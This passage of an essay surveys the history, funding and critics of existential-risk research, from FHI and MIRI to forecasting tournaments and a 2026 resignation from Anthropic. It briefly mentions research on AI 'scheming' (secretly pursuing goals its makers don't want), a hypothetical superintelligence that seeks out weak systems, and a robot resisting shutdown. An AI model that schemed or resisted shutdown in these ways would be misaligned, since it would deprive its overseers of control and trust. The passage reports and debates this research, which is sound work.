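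MIRI is an independent charity, so it has only had to satisfy its donors. When Karnofsky advised people not to give to it in 2012, enough of its supporters ignored him to keep it funded. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong doubts about its research, and another $3.75 million in 2017.

MIRI was founded to build a superintelligence. It could change direction without a faculty's permission, and it did so in ways that few universities would have accepted. In 2018 it decided to keep most new research secret because it was afraid of helping people build dangerous AI. Two years later its leaders admitted that their main line of research had largely failed. In 2024 they made policy and public campaigning their priority, and MIRI now campaigns for governments to prevent the creation of a superintelligence.

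No faculty ever made MIRI publish papers that other academics could check. Sandberg complains that FHI's early staff had to write in a form the university would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects. Yet between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and five books, and many other academics cited them. The university's pressure probably helped make existential risk a respectable subject.

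FHI needed both a donor and a faculty, and either could stop its work. If each had a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing support in any year, the institute would have had a 14 per cent chance of lasting 19 years, compared with 38 per cent for a charity that depended on one equally reliable donor. A charity with several donors is safer still, as long as they don't all lose their money or change their minds at the same time.

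The Centre for the Governance of AI began in 2017 as a team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It became the institute's largest team, then left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It has done well as an independent organisation, which is some evidence that the faculty was holding it back, though a team confident enough to leave could probably also raise money easily.

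FLI is the most independent of the institutes. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it coins in another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, which it sold for about $665 million. It can now run for many years without a faculty's approval or another donor, so few people outside it could make it change course.

### Where people do the work now

Many of FHI's former researchers now work at AI companies, in government or at charities. Some had helped to shape AI before FHI closed. Ough credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both spent time there, with helping to create a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Every major chatbot company came to use some form of it.

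Companies have the best access to new AI systems, and they can pay researchers far more than a university can. But a safety researcher at a company can study only what the company allows and publish only what it approves. An AI company also has little reason to employ someone to study the risk from volcanoes, or whether a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. It grew out of a task force to which the government had promised £100 million, more than seven times Open Philanthropy's largest pledge to FHI. The United States created a similar body, where Christiano became head of AI safety in 2024. Government institutes can test companies' models without depending on the companies for money, but they need the companies' cooperation, and a new minister can change an institute's purpose. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute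 the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

Other former staff work at charities. Ord joined Forethought, a research group in Oxford unconnected to the university, and Sandberg moved to an independent institute in Stockholm. Some researchers work without an institute. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one fund that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Such grants suit people with an unusual idea and no academic post, but few can plan ten years of research on that amount.

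Oxford has lost university posts in the field. Ough's 2025 book cites the Global Priorities Institute as a similar institute that had survived the philosophy faculty. It was less eccentric than FHI, and its researchers published defences of longtermism and some of the most careful criticism of it. The institute closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its website.

What has happened elsewhere is less clear. More university computer scientists work on AI safety than did ten years ago, partly because FLI and Open Philanthropy have funded the work. Most of them study how AI systems behave and do not need to compare AI with plagues or nuclear war. There were always few posts for people who make such comparisons, and FHI's closure eliminated the largest group of these posts at any university.

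## Did these groups create the field or join it?

Transhumanists did the most to create existential risk studies as an academic field, while most Rationalists and AI researchers joined it later. This depends on what counts as the field. SJ Beard, a philosopher at CSER, co-wrote two histories with different starting points. Beard and Torres begin with Bostrom's 2002 paper, whereas Beard and Bronson credit scientists and philosophers of the 1940s. Both can be right, because the first is a history of a research field and the second is about people who tried to prevent catastrophe.

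There are at least two other accounts. The historian Thomas Moynihan describes a discovery that took centuries. Tallinn and Price, who took part, describe chance meetings and an argument they couldn't dismiss.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres separate their waves by how researchers define risk, what they value, and how they classify and study dangers. Researchers in Bostrom's wave wanted to protect a posthuman future. Effective altruists brought in many new people who were not committed to transhumanism. Effective altruists judged problems by how important and neglected they were, and how easy it would be to make progress on them.

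These questions can lead people to prioritise a smaller danger. Suppose nuclear war is twice as dangerous as AI, but the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing it and only $10 million on AI safety (all three figures are invented). Another $10 million would raise the nuclear budget by 1 per cent and double the AI budget. If the benefit is proportional to the percentage increase, the money does 50 times as much good when spent on AI. Beard and Torres say that many effective altruists put AI first for this kind of reason, and not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely catastrophe. The reasoning fails if nobody knows how to use the money to make AI safer.

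In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever but collapses after ten years. Bostrom would call that endurable because humanity recovers, but under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition it was an existential catastrophe as soon as the dictator took power.

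Many third-wave researchers came from subjects such as disaster studies and don't share the aim of maximising future value. They study how several weaknesses combine. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly and involve impressive technology, to slow ones such as soil erosion and freshwater shortages.

Rationalists are almost absent from Beard and Torres's history. They describe Overcoming Bias as a blog associated with effective altruism, although it started five years before that name was coined. They also credit effective altruists with helping to found CSER, but Tallinn's taxi ride with Price suggests that Yudkowsky's essays mattered more.

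### A discovery that took centuries

Moynihan starts much earlier, because people had to give up several beliefs before they could imagine extinction. Hear This Idea summarises his argument that most Western thinkers believed nothing of value could permanently vanish from the universe. Aristotle thought people had developed and lost each art and science infinitely many times. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see had inhabitants. Someone who believes that minds exist throughout the universe would see the death of everyone on Earth as a local loss.

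Religious stories about the end of the world did little to change this. In most of them, God ends the world for a reason and conscious life continues elsewhere, whereas extinction could be a pointless accident with nobody left. Fossils then showed that species could disappear, and Darwin placed people among the animals. Bayes's rule helped people put probabilities on events that had never happened. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, failing to prevent human extinction would be the greatest crime imaginable.

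Moynihan looked for progress in the history of ideas because he wanted to answer scholars who use history to discredit present beliefs, so it is unsurprising that his story leads up to the present field. He explains well why nobody wrote Bostrom's paper in 1302, but his explanation is weaker for 1902, when all these ideas were available.

Part of the answer, according to Beard and Torres, is that until the second half of the 20th century, the gradual running down of the universe was almost the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone. Even in the late 1980s, some doubted that the mass extinctions in the fossil record had happened. The discovery of a huge crater in Mexico, which supported the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, helped settle the matter in about 1990.

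### Scientists and protesters

Beard and Bronson also describe a convergence, but between people worried about nuclear weapons and people worried about the environment. The two groups came together through work on nuclear winter, when Paul Ehrlich, known for his warnings about overpopulation, worked with Carl Sagan.

Their history includes protesters as well as scientists. Bertrand Russell helped set up a civil disobedience group, partly because newspapers were losing interest in ordinary campaigning. In his last speech, in 1968, Martin Luther King said the choice was now "nonviolence or nonexistence". In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. The Doomsday Clock stood at three minutes to midnight in 1984 and at seventeen minutes in 1991.

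A politician's remark is weak evidence of why he agreed to arms control. The clock reflects the judgement of the *Bulletin*, which Bronson was running when she co-wrote the chapter. Still, it is hard to name anything FHI or CSER has done that reduced a danger as much as those treaties did.

### What the dates show

If these accounts are right, they should lead us to expect different things.

| Account | What one would expect to find |
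|---|---|
| Three waves | Early work is narrow and transhumanist, and new people later bring new subjects |
| A long discovery | Several people reach the idea separately once the necessary science exists |
| Nuclear and environmental scientists | The field appears when their fears are greatest, and its researchers cite them |
| Chance meetings | Institutes depend on who happened to meet whom |

The dates support Moynihan fairly well. Asimov, Leslie, Bostrom and Rees all surveyed a wide range of dangers between 1979 and 2003. Bostrom knew Leslie's work, so they weren't wholly independent, but it no longer took one exceptional person to think of the idea.

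The timing suggests that the field did not grow directly out of fear of nuclear war alone. If it had, it should have appeared in about 1984. Bostrom presented his paper in 2001, ten years after the Doomsday Clock reached its safest setting, and three of the four sudden disasters he considered most likely had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The meetings in the café and the taxi explain why a centre opened at Cambridge in 2012. But Seth Baum, a risk scholar, had founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute the year before, and the Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. Three institutes in four years seem too many to be a coincidence. Tallinn helped to found two of them and gave money to the third, so the support of one donor who was convinced of the risk may explain more than the meetings do.

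### What the citations show

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open database for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped the documents by how many references they shared, giving less weight to widely cited works. For example, if 400 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, two documents that share it get only 1/400 of a point, while two that share a report on grain stores cited by only four documents get a quarter of a point.

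Jehn and colleagues reviewed ten clusters of publications after removing irrelevant ones. One cluster consists of the field's founding texts, and its references overlap most with those of the clusters on AI and climate change. They think this is because many early scholars were especially interested in AI. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI.

Transhumanism has its own cluster, which includes a debate over whether people should use biology to make themselves more moral and so less likely to destroy the world. Julian Savulescu, who told Bostrom about James Martin's plans, helped start that debate. This is good evidence that transhumanism influenced the academic field as well as its founder's private opinions.

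There is no cluster for nuclear war. Most research on it shares too few references with the rest to be connected, and the same seems true of research on asteroids and the collapse of ecosystems. The scientists Beard and Bronson describe were studying these dangers before Bostrom named the field, but few of their successors have joined it.

The study also supports part of the three-wave history. Founding texts and work on governance dominated until about 2010, and the subjects then became more varied. The mix of subjects has changed little since, apart from new work on food security from 2015 and a burst of papers on pandemics in 2020. This stability is only weak evidence against a third wave, because a wave of new values might not show up in a count of subjects.

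The search terms limit what the study can show. Bostrom introduced one of the phrases and helped to popularise the other, so any search for them will put him near the centre. The search also misses much Rationalist work, because researchers publish a lot of technical AI safety work on sites such as the Alignment Forum, outside academic databases. The study therefore probably understates the contributions of both nuclear scientists and Rationalists.

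A broader method gives nuclear scientists more prominence. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes how 51 people judged whether 10,001 publications were relevant to existential risk. A neural network trained on their decisions now selects new publications each month for people to check. According to an estimate on CSER's *Machine Learning* page, only about 307 of the 1,278 publications selected by one version were relevant, so a person would have to reject about three for each one kept.

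CSER's bibliography accepts publications on any global risk that could kill at least about ten million people, even if they use neither of the field's phrases. Its *All publications* list includes a 2019 paper on war between India and Pakistan alongside one by Bostrom from the same year. Richard Turco and Owen Toon, who co-wrote the paper on India and Pakistan, had worked with Sagan on the original nuclear winter study. They were in the field before Bostrom if it includes everyone who studies such dangers, but they may never have joined it if it includes only people who call their subject existential risk.

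### Who works with whom

The waves overlap a great deal in practice, as Beard and Torres acknowledge. Anders Sandberg went from the Extropians' list to FHI, and later co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) with eleven others, including Luke Kemp, who had co-written a well-known attack on the field's "techno-utopian" assumptions. Sandberg and Kemp can't belong to wholly separate camps if they wrote a paper together, though they may still disagree about the future.

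The writers' careers also help explain why the accounts differ. Moynihan worked with FHI, and his history makes the discovery of extinction central to modern thought. Bronson's chapter follows the *Bulletin*'s clock. Beard and Torres had both contributed to the newer research that their history ends with. Each history gives a large role to something its authors knew well, though that doesn't make it wrong.

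### A volcano and an export ban

The best example of the third wave is a scheme that Shahar Avin and five colleagues at CSER published in 2018. Beard and Torres explain that it breaks any danger into the same three parts: which essential systems would fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why nobody would prevent or limit it.

A very large volcanic eruption would first make temperatures intolerable and then cause the food supply to fail. Winds would spread the particles that block sunlight, and trade could spread food shortages to countries with normal harvests. People might fail to prepare because they had never seen such an eruption, or governments might fail to cooperate once it happened.

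A hypothetical example shows how much cooperation could matter. Suppose the world normally grows and eats 100 units of grain. Exporting countries grow 60 and eat 40, while importing countries grow 40 and eat 60. The eruption then cuts every harvest by a fifth, and no country has grain in reserve.

| | Grain needed | Grain harvested | Share of need met if all share equally | Share of need met if exports stop |
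|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting countries | 40 | 48 | 80% | 120% |
| Importing countries | 60 | 32 | 80% | 53% |

If countries share food equally after the eruption, everyone goes hungry but most people might survive. If exports stop, one group has more food than it needs while the other has little more than half of what it needs. Nobody can prevent the eruption, but governments could agree beforehand to keep trading. The same agreement would help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, which a researcher who studied only volcanoes might not notice.

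The scheme is probably less useful against a hostile superintelligence, which, unlike a volcano, might look for the weakest system or change its plans when people repair one. According to Jehn and colleagues, Avin and his colleagues included weaponised AI as only one of their eight main dangers, alongside others such as natural pandemics and the collapse of ecosystems.

None of the six authors came from AI research, going by the disciplines Beard and Torres give. Bonnie Wintle was an ecologist, William Sutherland a conservation biologist and Julius Weitzdörfer a specialist in disaster law. Avin was a philosopher of science, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh a geneticist and Martin Rees a cosmologist. The meeting of Rationalists and AI researchers explains little about the six authors' ideas, but it helps explain where they worked, because Tallinn had co-founded CSER and helped pay for it.

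It explains even less about Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen. They argued that a small shock could destroy an already fragile civilisation, and called such disasters "boring apocalypses".

### If there had been no transhumanists or Rationalists

If there had been no transhumanists or Rationalists, but Leslie, Rees and the nuclear winter researchers had done the same work, there would still have been books comparing many dangers. AI would have been among those dangers, because Leslie included intelligent machines in 1996 and Rees discussed AI in 2003.

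It is less clear that anyone would have founded an institute. Leslie never did, and Rees did so only nine years after his book, when Price brought him together with Tallinn. James Martin would presumably still have given Oxford money for research on the future, and some of it might have gone to a group studying global disasters. The *Bulletin* might have become the main meeting place. Beard and Bronson report that in 2007 it began to consider climate change when setting its clock, and that it later added disruptive technologies.

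Such a field would probably have used a term like "global catastrophic risk" and focused mainly on harm to living people. Bostrom's interest in lost potential came from his hopes for posthumanity, which few of these scientists shared.

If transhumanists hadn't set the agenda, AI would probably have been a minor subject until quite recently. A study cited by Jehn and colleagues found that 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war, and other dangers hardly appeared. Diplomats have their own reasons to discuss nuclear weapons, but this is a rough guide to what people worry about without transhumanist influence.

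Progress in AI would eventually have changed that. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed because machines improved faster than they expected, and could have reached that conclusion without Yudkowsky. They would have had far less earlier work to draw on, and fewer colleagues already trying to make AI safe. But without transhumanists and Rationalists, powerful AI might also have arrived later, giving everyone more time to prepare. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through the Singularity Institute, and fear of AI helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

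## Do the field's origins bias its conclusions?

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is a mistake philosophers call the **genetic fallacy**. The chemist August Kekulé said he realised that the benzene molecule was a ring after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but later experiments showed that he was right. Likewise, the fact that Bostrom was a transhumanist doesn't show that superintelligence would be harmless.

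A field's origins are better evidence about its conclusions when nobody has tested those conclusions by experiment. People who share a background often find the same premises obvious and may argue for years without questioning them. Someone who knows that background can guess which premises went unquestioned and check whether they are true.

### A minority's ethics

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk*, released in December 2021. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" combining transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which says we should maximise the sum of well-being, even by creating more people. In their view, Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on all three.

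That definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, doesn't distinguish between disasters in the same category, even though one can be worse than another.

Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that the approach is unusual. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, only 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the most popular of the named theories, deontology, which bases ethics on duties, was favoured by only about 26 per cent, so none of them represents philosophers as a whole, or humanity.

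Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory may be true, but they worry about a small group relying on such a theory to give advice that affects everybody. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if technology ever made mass destruction easy, the world might need extremely intrusive surveillance and policing to prevent it. Someone who thinks 10³⁸ future lives are at stake could accept a high risk of tyranny in exchange for that protection, but the people who would have to live under surveillance might not.

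Toby Ord has the best reply. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he leaves open what that potential is. He wants people to make the world safe first and then decide together what to do with the future, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can protect humanity's potential without knowing what it is. If a world government permanently banned genetic enhancement, a transhumanist would say it had destroyed our potential, while someone else might say it had saved it.

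This objection is much weaker against research on extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Cremer and Kemp therefore suggest studying how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad they would be. That would leave most work on volcanoes and pandemics unchanged, but it would make a larger difference to Bostrom's "crunches" and "shrieks", some of which are disasters only for people who share his hopes.

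### TESCREAL and the 1996 email

Émile Torres, who co-wrote the three-wave history and used to be a longtermist, makes a more hostile case with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, they coined that acronym in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmism is close to Extropianism.)

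Gebru and Torres argue that these movements provide much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. They trace the movements' values to early 20th-century eugenics, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Transhumanism, one of the field's origins, has real ties to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, is described in an article from the University of Fribourg as an ardent eugenicist and the movement's intellectual father. In 1962 he was still warning that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that people with supposedly worse genes were having more children than others.

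But Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund and was the first head of UNESCO. If his eugenics discredits transhumanism, it should discredit wildlife conservation too. A better test is whether his ideas affected the research. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures" among the crunches, because less intelligent people might have more children. But he points out that IQ scores have been rising, and says that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it. So the eugenicists' worry appears in the field's founding paper, but had little effect on its conclusions.

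Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians is more damaging to him personally. He was 23, and the discussion was about whether to state offensive opinions bluntly. He gave a claim about race and intelligence as an example of a sentence he liked and thought true, and used a racial slur to show how most people would hear it.

In his January 2023 apology, he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He said he didn't support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. He also said he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between ethnic groups and would leave that question to others.

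The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words within days. On its online forum, people argued at length over whether he should have said plainly that the claim was false. Some thought he had apologised for the slur but still held the opinion, while others thought he was right not to take a position on a subject he hadn't studied. Torres saw the email as a sign that racism and eugenics ran through the whole movement.

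The email is good evidence of what one founder believed at 23, and his apology leaves room for doubt about how much he changed his mind. It has some relevance to judgements about what humanity's potential consists in. People who rank one another by intelligence may too easily assume that a future with cleverer minds is a better one, and much of Bostrom's case for posthumanity depends on that assumption. The email has no bearing on whether a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off.

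In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about almost everything. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan has long written as a member of the Rationalist and effective altruist communities, so this is an insider's defence.

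Brennan also concedes to the critics that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other because they share several assumptions. Both believe that human minds aren't special, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who disagree fiercely but both believe in elections. If that is right, the acronym is a fairly good guide to which premises people in Silicon Valley forget to defend, even though it is a poor guide to what any one person believes.

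In its guide to the paper, Globaia similarly allows that not everyone linked to these movements holds all the views. But Brennan has a stronger point about Torres's fear that longtermists will sacrifice living people to future ones. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years can make preventing that a priority without caring about the year 3000, so most of that disagreement is about facts.

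### Forums, forecasts and prizes

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in AI safety form their beliefs. It draws on online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping communities had merged into one, whose members recruit one another and build on one another's work.

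A typical recruit is a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. The student discusses AI on the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading papers that other members post. At each stage, the people who judge the student's ideas have mostly read the same books. Shazeda Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and that people build on it very quickly because they think the matter is urgent.

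Self-selection could make agreement among AI safety researchers misleading. Suppose 1,000 students read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its argument persuades 50 of them. Forty of those 50 go to work on AI safety, along with ten students who weren't persuaded. A survey of these 50 researchers would show that 80 per cent accept the argument, although it persuaded only 5 per cent of the students who read it.

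Ahmed and her colleagues can't show that any belief in the community is false, because a field that had discovered a real danger would also recruit students, hold competitions and share a reading list. To show that AI safety was unusually closed, Ahmed and her colleagues would have needed to compare it with another young field. Ahmed says they started by looking at the FTX Future Fund. People who apply to the same funder are likely to know one another, so this starting point would make any field look closely connected.

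The study also appeared in a critical setting, a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that included Gebru and Torres's paper. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who believed that wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications. This setting doesn't make the study wrong, any more than Bostrom's background makes him wrong.

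The field's essay prizes are mixed evidence of its openness to criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates about AI. It put the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15 per cent, and an argument could win the full amount by moving this below 3 per cent or above 75. FTX collapsed before the fund could pay anyone. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest the next year and gave its two first prizes, of $50,000 each, to essays that questioned common views in AI safety. The field isn't completely closed, since it offered money to people who disagreed with it, but its own members set the questions and usually chose the winners, and someone who thought the whole subject was nonsense had little reason to enter.

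Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives better evidence of insularity. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which helped to build the system the article criticises, and this makes the criticism more credible. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that a professional job in AI alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

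The same article describes a warning from researchers about studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. They compared these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. People who had spent years with the animals saw sentences in their gestures, but critics later found that a chimpanzee had mostly been copying its trainers. A researcher who expects an AI to scheme may read intention into its answers in the same way. Those who gave the warning still took the danger seriously and asked for better experiments.

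Researchers have a reasonable case for working outside journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a group that tests AI systems for scheming, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. But outsiders can still check work that is published quickly. A team could post a paper immediately, then pay a sceptical psychologist or statistician to look for flaws in it.

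### Sexy and unsexy risks

Karin Kuhlemann called risks "sexy" if they were sudden, involved technology, and fitted neatly into a subject that experts already studied. An AI takeover or an engineered virus meets all three criteria, and an asteroid comes close if engineers have to deflect it. "Unsexy" risks come from many people's ordinary behaviour, so no profession feels responsible for them. She thought people who liked technology would naturally prefer the sexy risks.

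Her main example, overpopulation, is a poor one. Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, and in 2024 the United Nations expected the world's population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. Her examples of soil erosion and water shortages are better, because slow damage can make a sudden disaster much worse, even if nobody would list it among the things that could kill everyone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption or nuclear war this century, and a 10 per cent chance that civilisation would never recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse is then 1 per cent. If soil erosion and water shortages raise the second chance to 30 per cent, the risk of permanent collapse triples to 3 per cent.

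The usual reply is that slow problems give people time to respond and that many scientists outside the field already study them. Both points are true, and they are good reasons for a small field to spend most of its time on sudden risks, but not to leave slow ones out of its calculations. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers should ask how much climate change adds to total existential risk, instead of whether it is an existential risk itself. The third wave of researchers has started to do this.

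### Does AI deserve its high rank?

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. AI accounted for one in ten and climate change for one in a thousand. (Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists mistake the one in six for a chance of extinction. Brennan makes the same mistake with the figure for climate change.)

AI may rank high among existential risks partly because there is so little data about it. A writer can describe every step from a superintelligence to the last human death because nobody has measurements that rule out any of the steps. Climate scientists have a great deal of data, which leaves them less room to speculate. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field looking for one hazard that kills everyone will end up writing science fiction, and others have made the same criticism.

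Estimates like Ord's also have weak support. Beard and two colleagues (2020) reviewed methods for estimating existential risks and found that the community often used poor versions when better ones existed. A later edition, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, opens with Carl Sagan's remark that predictions of apocalypse need higher standards of evidence than other claims.

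Insiders examined the claim that AI is dangerous. Hanson attacked Yudkowsky's version of it in 2008, as did Karnofsky in 2012. Insiders spent much less time on whether people should stop building powerful AI. Cremer and Kemp noted that Ord considered AI the greatest danger of the century, yet recommended research on making it safe rather than delaying or banning it. One would expect this in a field whose founder counted the permanent loss of advanced technology as a catastrophe. Another reason was that many people thought a ban would never work. Still, the field's transhumanist origins seem to have affected what it recommended more than how it ranked AI among the risks.

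People outside the field can help test the ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts on several dangers and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. About 40% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with about 10% of superforecasters. The table gives their median estimates for the period up to 2100.

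| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Specialists and superforecasters both thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, so AI's high rank among extinction risks doesn't depend only on people from the Rationalist and effective altruist communities. But the two groups disagreed about the size of the risk, with the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI about eight times the superforecasters'.

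The ranking also depends on values, as Cremer and Kemp would predict. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' figures imply at least 44 million expected deaths from AI and at least 37 million from nuclear war. Someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably treat the two dangers as about equal. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, extinction matters most, and by the same figures AI is about five times as great an extinction threat as nuclear war.

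These estimates predate ChatGPT. The superforecasters also gave only about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI, though solving olympiad problems is very different from causing human extinction.

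Other support comes from people whose views didn't depend on these communities. Turing and Wiener warned about control before any of the communities existed, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds late, against their own interests. Gebru and Torres themselves oppose building AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument that nobody can build such a system safely when its uses are undefined, whereas an engineer can test a bridge because everyone knows what it is for. Their position supports caution about AI but not Ord's estimate, because they don't expect AGI to wipe out humanity.

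### The argument over Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a warning about AI companies, giving up shares that were due to vest two months later (Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, so he isn't an independent witness, though he does know what the company is doing.

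Within about a week, reporters had looked into Coxon's past. He is a 27-year-old British mathematician who read *Superintelligence* at school and later spent time among London's Rationalists, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He said he decided to resign on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly spread his statement. Supporters of faster AI development called this a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies.

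The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the charge at length in a blog post, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He describes Coxon as a long-time "doomer" who entered the industry and then chose his moment to speak, with his network's help, but he concedes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Goertzel is hardly an outsider himself, as he was once research director of the Singularity Institute and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Gebru and Torres could therefore put both men in the same bundle, even though the two were on opposite sides.

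The reporting fits only part of Goertzel's account. Coxon had Rationalist ties before he worked in AI, and he got help with publicity. But a former colleague at OpenAI remembers him as a "normal researcher", and he kept training models even though a friend had tried to talk him out of it because it might be dangerous. He seems more likely to have changed his mind slowly than to have been carrying out a plan.

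Organised publicity for a warning is poor evidence that the warning is wrong. Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before his group's paper appeared in *Science*. His estimates were too high, but researchers learned that from better models of the atmosphere, not from the way he publicised them.

Two business leaders, both with money at stake, disagreed about the warning. Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies need, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

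A commentator on the American political site Talking Points Memo finds Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism absurd, and is uneasy that so many people who fear AI come from that world. But the commentator avoids the genetic fallacy, warning that this doesn't mean AI is fine. Another commentary on the site points out that the same communities are everywhere among the people building AI, which makes it hard to argue that a Rationalist background simply produces fear. It may produce a belief that superintelligence is possible and close, which leads some people to build it and others to try to stop them.

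Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and perhaps the best-known Rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, defended that belief in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Their exchange was commentary too, and it was bad-tempered. Alexander accused Pinker of making personal attacks on social media. Pinker denied it and gave four arguments against the fear of superintelligence. The first was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing.

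Alexander answered that each generation of AI had been better than the last at nearly everything. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He recalled that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and that the next generation succeeded at this. He also compared intelligence with size, saying that people can argue about whether a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, fat one, but that a cruise ship is bigger than both.

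This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing could be generally more intelligent than a person. It doesn't address another part of Pinker's argument, that any mind is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. A machine might reason far better than any biologist and still have to wait weeks for cells to grow in a dish.
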